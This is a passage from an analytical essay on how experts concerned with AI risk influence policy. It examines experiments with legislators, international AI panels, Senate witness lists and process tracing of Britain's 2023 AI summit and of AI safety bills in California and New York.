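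The percentages in the table are relative increases. If 10% of offices had engaged with the plain email, 12.8% would have engaged with the expert information and 13.4% with a story. That gap is too small to show that stories work better, but expert information had no advantage over a story. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about economic and technological competition. At least in 2021, then, state legislators were as willing to hear about the harms that concern AI ethics researchers as about the race with China, though none of the emails warned of catastrophe.

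Clicks are a weak measure of persuasion, and every email came from the same think tank, so the experiment did not test whether legislators prefer independent experts to companies. It was also a single trial, run a year before the release of ChatGPT. By comparison, researchers at Penn State have run five randomised trials of personal stories in emails to legislators about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The AI experiment is worth repeating because politics may have changed how legislators respond. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Schiff and co-authors, used a survey of 129 state legislators to examine whether AI, which began as a bipartisan subject, was becoming a partisan one. If it is, a legislator's party may now affect the response more than the contents of an email do.

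Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members. All these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a third of the offices about the donations. The requests were otherwise the same. The email did not say whether the members had donated to that particular representative, so the offices may have responded out of hope for a future donation or fear that it would go to an opponent.

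Offices that knew about the donations were not much more likely to grant a meeting of some kind (48% against 43%, a gap that could easily be due to chance), but they were more likely to grant one with more senior people. Eight of these 64 offices did so (12.5%), compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). These numbers are small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

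The finding matters for AI because both sides of the argument include large political donors. An expert whose visit reminds an office of those donors might meet the chief of staff, while an equally good expert without such connections might meet a junior assistant. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment involved ordinary members of a campaign group. Their visits also had no visible effect on policy. Only nine representatives later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two experimental groups, and some of them had never answered the request for a meeting. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to legislation after donors gain access.

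The Brazilian experiment is the only one of the three to detect a change in policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. In one such study, in Peru, simple letters had raised compliance by 10%. Another 937 mayors received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipalities sent reminders, and 32% of those in the uninvited group did.

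Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing them with everyone else would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the random invitation to estimate the effect of attending. An increase of 10 points among those who attended amounts to roughly 4 points across all invited mayors.

The session may have worked because it reminded mayors that unpaid tax was a problem, or because a trusted organisation made the recommendation, rather than because of the evidence. But a separate experiment by the same team suggests that politicians care about evidence. Officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. Most changed their estimate of the programmes' effect when they saw the result, though about a quarter did not. Officials gave more weight to larger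 studies.

AI policy is harder to influence than the use of reminder letters, which are cheap and uncontroversial and which a mayor can introduce without a legislature's approval. A licensing system for AI developers would be expensive, companies would fight it, and no trial has shown that it prevents catastrophes. The Brazilian result therefore gives more reason to expect influence over a small technical measure, such as the contents of an incident report, than over a halt to AI development.

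### A random order of briefings

Nobody has yet combined the strengths of these experiments in a test of independent AI experts. A group of experts planning to brief every office in a legislature over a year could make such a test possible by visiting a randomly chosen half in the first six months. Researchers would compare the two halves before the second round began, and every lawmaker would still be offered a briefing.

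Before the first visit, the researchers should publish a definition of success. They might count an office as supportive if its member cosponsors or publicly endorses a particular bill, such as one requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They could also search speeches for arguments that appeared in the briefing. Scott, Collier and colleagues, in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, measured a similar outcome, state legislators' use of research in public discourse, in a randomised trial of a method for sending them research. Briefings themselves have also been randomised before, by Zelizer (2018) in *Legislating while Learning*, which used field experiments to study how staff briefings and colleagues' opinions affect legislators' positions.

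The experiment should also vary the speaker. If independent experts, company employees and congressional researchers gave the same presentation and had the same effect, the information would matter more than who presented it. If only the independent experts changed lawmakers' minds, the critics would have evidence that these experts have a special influence, though perhaps only because lawmakers trust them more.

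The main obstacle is the number of politicians. Suppose 20% of offices would support the bill without a briefing and 30% would support it after one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the *power* of the test) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of offices needed in each half is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293

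The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power, and the 0.25 is the average of the two levels of support. The experiment needs 586 offices in all, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

The shortage would be worse in practice because many offices would refuse to take part. About 45% of the offices in Kalla and Broockman's experiment agreed to a meeting at any level. At that rate, about 240 congressional offices would accept.

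| Offices taking part | Offices in each half | Chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The number needed | 293 | 80% |
| Every voting member of Congress | 267 or 268 | 76% |
| 45% of the voting members | 120 | 43% |

With 120 offices in each half, the experiment would be more likely to miss a ten-point effect than to find it. For the experiment to have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect, the briefings would have to raise support from 20% to about 36%, which is a lot to expect from one meeting. Finding no effect in Congress would therefore not show that the experts lacked influence. Researchers could improve the odds of detection somewhat by grouping offices with similar voting records and randomising within each group, as Kalla and Broockman did.

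State legislatures offer a better chance of detecting an effect, since the Schiffs emailed more than 7,300 offices. If researchers randomised the invitations and 38% of offices accepted, as in Brazil, a ten-point effect on those who attended would shrink to 3.8 points across all the offices invited. Detecting that would take about 1,860 offices in each group, or 3,700 in all. There are enough state legislators for this, but the experts would have to give about 700 briefings in the first round alone, five times as many as García Martínez had given by February 2026. Video calls would make that more feasible, but would lose some of the personal contact that critics consider important.

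Lawmakers also talk to one another. ControlAI asks politicians to introduce it to colleagues so that its message spreads, but in an experiment this could expose offices still waiting for a briefing to the message and make the briefings look less effective. Randomising whole state legislatures would reduce the problem, but with only 50 states the sample would be small. In Congress, the waiting offices would also hear from other groups and from colleagues. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, planned a bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI in September 2026, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An experiment there would therefore measure the effect of one more briefing rather than the effect of hearing from experts at all.

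Even a large experiment would measure an average, but the small-circle claim is often about a few powerful people. A committee chair who drops one clause from a bill can matter more than 50 new supporters who never get to vote on it. Researchers cannot learn much by randomising three committee chairs, and they cannot assign anyone a ten-year friendship with a senator's adviser. To study those relationships, they would need process tracing.

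## Experts in official panels and documents

Governments also consult experts through panels and hearings, which leave far better records than private briefings. Two international panels now review the evidence on AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

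### How the two panels work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists its contributors and most of their employers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) and *Panel Members* give similar details for the UN panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate advisers; Bengio leads the writers | The Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them |
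| Size | 34 writers including Bengio, 24 senior advisers and the governments' nominees | 40 members |
| Where they work | Universities, think tanks and nonprofits | Mostly universities and research institutes; at least seven hold company posts |
| Who pays | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, supply the staff | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
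| Who controls the text | The writers, with Bengio ultimately responsible | The members, by "broad consensus" |

The two groups are independent in different senses. None of the Safety Report's writers lists an AI company as an employer, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The UN calls all the members of its panel independent experts because they serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from anyone. But Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind and Maximilian Nickel for Meta, so neither would pass the employment test. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. Ukraine raised his ties to Russian institutions as a possible conflict of interest and abstained from the vote on the appointments, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

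Governments have little control over the Safety Report or the UN panel's findings. Their nominees to the Safety Report give only technical feedback, and the procedures published by the UK government (2024) allow the writers to record dissenting views when they cannot reach consensus. According to the UN's FAQ, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended excluding anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the panel's main expert committee. They also wanted a council of 40 states that could change the report by a two-thirds vote, because governments would then be more likely to use it. The UN rejected both ideas. Panel members may work for companies if they disclose their interests, and states cannot amend the panel's reports.

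### What governments have done with the findings

Neither panel recommends policies, so it is hard to trace a law to either. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the Safety Report, and India hosted the summit that showcased it. The governments' nominees agreed to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources did so on a web page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which summarises the findings and names the Australian contributors.

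According to Mila, the UN panel's findings went to a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its next annual report will inform another such meeting in New York in May 2027. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This was his own conclusion, because the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy.

None of this shows that any government changed a policy. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not nominate an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report. It also voted against the UN appointments, which passed 117 to 2, and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

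A European panel has a more direct route to policy. The European Commission appointed its 60 experts to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. They can alert the Commission's AI Office to dangerous models and advise it on which models the strictest rules should cover. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. If the AI Office later acts on one of the panel's alerts, investigators can compare the decision with the dated alert.

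### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the UN report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complain that readers cannot check whether the panel serves anyone's interests, though they do not accuse it of doing so. The UN named the donors without saying how much each gave or on what conditions, and the report contained no declarations of the members' interests. The panel warned that developers assess their own models, yet relied heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. Although its mandate is to document disagreement, it presented a smooth consensus.

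Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, its deliberations and its members' competing views. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy mandate. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that proposed the panel.

The UN had addressed some of these concerns before the article appeared. The critics thought it unclear whether states could filter the report, but the UN's FAQ rules out any UN review of the findings. Under the FAQ, members must also disclose their interests, though there is no promise to publish the disclosures. The UN says that staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These are assurances rather than the itemised evidence the critics want. The European Commission publishes its panel members'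 declarations of interests, so the UN could presumably do the same.

Tucker and colleagues also think the report gives too much prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and that this mirrors the research of some of the panel's best-known members. The table of contents offers only limited support for this criticism. Of the eight headings under "What does the evidence show?", two concern the dangers of fast-improving systems and AI agents. The others cover the concentration of AI development, unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, misinformation and human rights. The executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes", but only after describing sexual deepfakes and harm to users' mental health.

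### Who sits on both

Four of the 40 members of the UN panel also contributed to the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran is listed as an author. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, is also listed as an author. Only Bengio belongs to the team that wrote the text.

Well-known professors in any field tend to receive several appointments, so an overlap of four people is not remarkable in itself. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers with no special focus on catastrophe, also has four members on the UN panel. One of them, ELLIS co-founder Schölkopf, is also among the four people in the overlap.

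The share of members from groups concerned mainly with catastrophe depends on how strictly one defines such groups. A strict definition would include Bengio's AI safety nonprofit LawZero, Apollo Research, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Forethought, which studies the arrival of superintelligent AI. A looser definition would add six research and policy groups that work on advanced AI: the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the KIRA Center, Concordia AI, Epoch AI, and Telic Research.

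| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report writers (34) | 5 (15%) | 11 (32%) |
| UN panel members (40) | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |

These figures show where people work and don't measure their opinions. A university professor may fear catastrophe more than someone at a think tank does. The figures also leave out the Safety Report's advisers, who hold a wide range of views. The advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also the sceptic Narayanan. Kapoor, another sceptic, is one of the report's writers.

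The European panel is closer to the AI safety field. At least ten of its 60 members worked on the Safety Report or reviewed it informally, and at least four work for safety nonprofits: Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, which announced his appointment in *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Crane's theory of invisible colleges predicts this pattern. But the Commission was looking for people who can test advanced models, and few organisations outside AI companies do that work. Bengio is the only person on both the European and UN panels.

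### Counting witnesses

Parliamentary witness lists also show whom legislators chose to hear in public. No one seems to have published a count of AI witnesses by their views on risk, but one complete set of hearings has few enough witnesses to count by hand. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines this set, the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two of the six dealt with narrower subjects, journalism and election deepfakes.

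| Witnesses | All six hearings | Without journalism and deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 11 | 5 |
| Independent experts who stress catastrophe | 4 | 4 |
| Other independent experts | 4 | 4 |
| Others | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 13 |

The four who stress catastrophe are Bengio, Russell, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee. The other four independent experts are Marcus, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, and David Evan Harris, who once worked at Meta. Catastrophe experts made up 31% of the witnesses on AI in general and 19% of the witnesses in the series. On either count, the subcommittee heard more people from business than catastrophe experts, and as many independent experts with other concerns.

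Senators who run a hearing can invite witnesses who will support what they already plan to do. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published their plan to license AI developers four days before the September 2023 hearing on legislation, so the witnesses that day could not have inspired it. Earlier witnesses might have, but one of those who had recommended licensing was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The witness list alone would therefore not show whether the idea came from an independent expert or a company.

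In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", a title that suggests what its organisers wanted to hear. The witnesses came from industry and described AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. Taken alone, the hearing would suggest that experts on catastrophic AI risk had no access to the Senate.

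### Counting citations

Citations in an official document show which research its writers thought worth mentioning. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) describes Overton, the largest tool for counting these citations. Launched in 2019, Overton is a searchable index of policy documents that links each one to the research it cites and to other policy documents. It counts publications by think tanks and campaign groups as policy documents, so if the Centre for the Governance of AI cited a paper from Apollo Research, Overton could record a policy citation even if no official had read either publication. A fair count for AI would have to separate government documents from all others, and few such counts have been published.

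The UN report's 386 references include a 2015 paper on *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the paper with Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it. The citation doesn't prove that the rationalists have gained influence at the UN, though a critic could present it that way. A report on whether people can control AI would probably cite an early paper on the subject whoever wrote it, and a single reference doesn't show that the paper changed anyone's conclusion.

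Some citations are there only to make a settled position look well researched. Others are duplicates. The UN list includes at least five works twice, among them a report on AI companions from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, so a simple count would credit the centre twice for the same work. Experts can also influence policy without being cited, for instance when an official takes an idea from a conversation.

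Earlier drafts can show which citations mattered. If a rule's threshold moved to match a paper's result, the paper probably affected it.

### Comparing the wording

Shared wording can be stronger evidence of influence, because two people seldom write the same long sentence by chance. An investigator compares a proposal with the law that followed, marks the matching passages, and checks which text came first. Copied mistakes and unusual numbers are better evidence than stock phrases such as "safe and trustworthy AI". The investigator then has to look for an older text that both could have borrowed from.

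The UN panel's mandate shows why that last step is necessary. In April 2025 Morse and two other academics published a proposal containing the phrase "evidence-based scientific assessments", which they were quoting from the UN's own draft of 19 March. The General Assembly adopted its resolution four months later, and the panel's mandate now includes the same phrase. The shared wording therefore does not show that the academics wrote part of the mandate. Their main original ideas, the ban on direct ties and the states' power to amend the text, are not in the final design.

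The Safety Report and the UN report also share the phrase "evidence dilemma", which means that governments must make decisions about AI before they have good evidence. Bengio is the obvious link, but other members or the staff could have carried the phrase over. The two summaries describe the dilemma differently. The Safety Report summary warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and that waiting can leave society exposed. The UN summary mentions only the danger of waiting too long. A program that searched for matching phrases would score the passages as similar and miss the difference that matters most to a legislator.

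### A circle with a public membership list

The panels weaken the small-circle claim in its usual form. The names of their members and of the UN's donors are public. Of the UN panel's 40 members, 39 come from outside the circle of catastrophe experts, and the members elected Bengio as co-chair.

The Safety Report fits the claim better. Its writers include a substantial minority from AI safety groups, and its informal reviewers include Hendrycks, Hobbhahn and Whittlestone. A critic would see this as the same network with official status, but the reviewers also include companies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, and the network could not exclude sceptics from the writing team. A public list of names also lets opponents object to particular people, as Ukraine did in the General Assembly.

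The choice of subjects may matter more than the choice of experts. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly because the UN panel would cover the wider ones. This division is sensible if governments read both reports. A government that reads only the Safety Report will read much less about discrimination than it did a year earlier, even without any private lobbying.

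## Case studies of laws and summits

Critics of the alleged circle often cite particular decisions as evidence, such as Britain's 2023 AI safety summit or California's laws on advanced models. Counts of witnesses and citations can't explain why a government made one decision rather than another. Process tracing suits these cases because researchers examine a single decision for the evidence that each explanation would have left.

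### How process tracing works

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the evidence for a causal claim into four kinds of test. The examples below use an invented claim that an expert persuaded a ministry to shorten the deadline for reporting AI accidents.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely | The minister praised the expert in a speech |
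| Hoop | The claim survives, without confirmation | The claim fails | The expert proposed the shorter deadline before the ministry changed its draft |
| Smoking gun | The claim is confirmed | The claim is somewhat weaker | An official's email tells the drafters to use the expert's figure |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals fail | The claim fails | A complete drafting file gives the expert as the reason for the change |

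Collier warns against treating these categories rigidly. In a 2019 addendum he recommends Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. They require estimates of how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the *prior*) and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% chance that the expert changed the deadline, then finds a meeting in the minister's diary. Such a meeting has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true, but also a 60% chance if it is false, since ministers meet many people. The new probability is:

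(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

Now suppose the investigator had found the official's email instead. Officials seldom write such things down, so the email has only a 30% chance of existing even if the claim is true. But it has a 2% chance of existing if the claim is false:

(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.09 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 87%

The email is less likely to be found than the diary entry, but it is much stronger evidence. It is 15 times as likely to be found if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with only 1.5 times for the diary entry. However, the absence of a diary entry is more informative than the absence of the email. If the diary showed no meeting, the probability that the claim is true would fall from 30% to about 10%, whereas failing to find the email would lower it only to 23%.

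Weak evidence can add up if the pieces are independent. Five independent traces as weak as the diary entry would together raise the probability from 30% to 76%. A speech, a news report of it and a newsletter quoting the report count as only one trace. In cases like The Stanford Review's, which lists many ties among people who already know one another, the ties may not be independent either.

The percentages are judgements, and people with different priors will still disagree. After finding the email, someone who began at 10% would reach about 63%, and someone who began at 60% would reach 96%.

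Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can operate together, as when an accident frightens a minister into consulting an expert. The calculation requires two mutually exclusive alternatives, so the investigator has to ask whether the experts made any difference, whatever else contributed.

### Britain in 2023: the order of events

Collier advises investigators to describe a situation at several moments before trying to explain how it changed. In March 2023, the British government published a white paper on AI regulation that described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". In April, the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity.

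On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* says its job was to accelerate Britain's capability in the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, quotes the aim of building "sovereign" national capabilities and mentions health care and education as uses. A day after the announcement, Pieters (2023) concluded in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the main motive appeared to be economic growth. His reading is good evidence that the taskforce did not begin as a victory for AI safety, because the forum's readers would have welcomed one.

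The tone changed within a month. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which all three company heads signed. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

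The government appointed Hogarth chair of the taskforce on 18 June. He was to report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. His main task in the following months was safety research for the summit. In September the government renamed his group the Frontier AI Taskforce, "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk", as ministers told UK Parliament. In about 20 weeks, the taskforce's main purpose had changed from building up British AI to testing AI developed by others.

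Sunak announced the summit 11 days before Hogarth's appointment, so Hogarth can't have proposed it in his role as chair, although his article may have affected the decision. Sunak can't have first learned of the subject from the extinction statement, because he had already discussed it with the company heads.

### Who staffed the taskforce

The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth's first progress report, names seven advisory board members. Two, Bengio and Christiano, were researchers concerned with catastrophic risk. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were a leading family doctor and Matt Clifford, an investor who was also preparing the summit for Sunak.

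The outside groups look more like the circle that critics describe. Hogarth announced partnerships with ARC Evals (the project that became METR), the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and said the taskforce would also work with Redwood Research and RAND. Five of these six had received money from donors linked to effective altruism, although RAND had many other sources of income. The taskforce's new researchers included people from Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's centre at Berkeley, as well as DeepMind and Microsoft.

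Hogarth attributed these choices to a shortage of experts. When he arrived, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Governments that want to test models for dangerous abilities have few places to recruit from, and many of the people with the right skills had worked for nonprofits that EA donors funded. The donors could therefore have influenced the taskforce without asking the government for anything, by paying years earlier to develop a field that officials later needed.

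Later recruitment was somewhat broader. Hogarth (2023) reported that by 30 October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations and had tripled the capacity of its research team. The new recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI.

Hogarth's report also contains the most direct claim that an expert affected British policy. He wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety. Hogarth was in a position to know, but he was also using Rajkumar's example to recruit more researchers. Under the employment rule, Rajkumar was an official at the time, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited him herself. His case shows how expertise can enter a government through hiring, as Haas expected, but it does not show that people outside government were directing him.

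### Politico's account and its rivals

In September 2023, Politico attributed much of Britain's change of course to effective altruism. It cited the taskforce's partners, the movement's support for Hogarth's appointment, Clifford's appeal to an EA conference in London for people to join the government, and plans for Whittlestone to work in the technology department one day a week. The AI ethics researcher Mhairi Aitken told Politico that attention to existential risk was a dangerous distraction from present harms. A government spokesperson disputed the movement's influence on AI policy and denied that Clifford was one of its core members.

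Politico's most specific evidence of access concerned a July paper on regulating "frontier" models. Whittlestone's think tank and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote it with academics and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to an internal memo, Whittlestone's think tank presented it to Sunak's special advisers on AI at Downing Street. In September the government announced that the summit would focus on frontier AI.

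The word "frontier" is weak evidence of the July paper's influence. On 7 June, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government had already promised to consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The paper therefore did not introduce the term, though it may have helped narrow the summit from AI in general to frontier systems. The paper also explored licences for the most powerful models, but the summit did not produce any. Because company staff had helped write the paper, even a perfect match with later policy would not separate the think tanks' influence from the companies'.

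The June announcement points to several other causes. It opens with the experts' warning about extinction, but then cites Sunak's meeting with the company heads, agreement among the G7 countries, Britain's freedom to act quickly outside the EU, and new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that Palantir, an American software company, had chosen Britain for its European AI headquarters, which suggests that the government wanted investment too.

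Observers at the time stressed the diplomacy and ambition behind Sunak's AI summit. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, presents it as a bid for global leadership, while acknowledging criticism of its short guest list and "doom-laden" focus. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* suggests that Sunak was thinking about his legacy and perhaps a later career in Silicon Valley. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) calls British leadership on AI safety something of a coup for Sunak, because few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to let Britain lead on global AI governance.

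These motives explain why Sunak would want a summit on AI, but not why he chose extreme risks as its subject. Marsh reports in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that Donelan justified the choice by saying nobody in the global discussions had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Other forums were already dealing with AI's wider effects, so a country looking for a role had reason to choose a neglected subject. Marsh, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, replies that many well-funded organisations already studied extreme risks and that governments should balance powerful interests instead of reinforcing them.

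ChatGPT's effect on policy is the hardest to separate from the experts' influence. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were panicking when Sunak announced the summit and had only begun to consider how to respond to advanced chatbots. Belfield, who identifies as an effective altruist, told Politico that think tanks concerned with existential risk had petitioned the government for years. He wasn't sure they had become any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. His account fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window.

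| Trace | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The June announcement cites the experts' warning | Straw in the wind | Passed, but company heads had signed the same warning |
| The experts' public warnings came before the government's change of emphasis | Hoop | Passed, but so did the release of ChatGPT and the company visit |
| EA-funded groups worked with the taskforce | Straw in the wind | Passed, though after the government had announced the summit |
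| An early plan for the summit omits extreme risks, and an expert's memo adds them | Smoking gun | No such documents are public |

The experts probably influenced the taskforce's work more than the decision to hold a summit. Sunak had several reasons to host one, each sufficient on its own, but the taskforce's shift from building AI to testing it required people who knew what to test for, and many of them came from the alleged circle. A different chair, with no record of worrying about superintelligence, might have kept closer to the April plan.

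### Competing claims to credit for Bletchley

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", according to a later UK government progress report. Britain also announced a permanent AI Safety Institute and backed the scientific report that Bengio would chair. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that the AI companies would give governments early access to their systems but that Sunak offered few details. By June, the companies had already promised the taskforce "early or priority access", so the summit extended an existing arrangement.

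EA groups aren't the only organisations that could claim credit. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that staff of the Carnegie Endowment, the long-established foreign policy think tank he then led, had worked with Britain behind the scenes. He said they had argued for the international panel and for testing models before release, and had helped to sketch the institute. These are three of the summit's main results. Cuéllar had reason to promote his think tank's work, as did RAND's chief executive in Washington, and checking either man's claim would require dated drafts.

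The government's science office consulted experts between April and September for a paper on the risks of frontier AI, and more than 50 contributed, according to the UK government (2023). This work began before Sunak met the company heads, while ministers still described the taskforce mainly in economic terms.

Even if a small circle set the summit's subject, it did not control what people said there. According to GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, people had worried before the summit that Britain leaned too far towards the "existential risk camp", but the programme left a lot of room for discussion. Cuéllar describes delegates who pressed for attention to bias, disinformation and lost jobs.

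### Two bills in California

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice, and Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Altman had told Congress that regulation was "essential", and AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts that testimony with his lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators accepted several, dropping a plan for a new regulatory agency and limiting the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom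 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

Newsom then asked a group led by Cuéllar, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford to advise him on frontier AI. Li, a well-known computer scientist, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow much of its advice. Independent experts therefore contributed to both outcomes, but in 2025 the experts with the most direct access to the governor were those he had chosen.

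New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating a text much closer to California's law. The negotiated text removed the ban and lowered the highest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

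| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Developer must be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Company reactions | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill | Anthropic endorsed it | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it |

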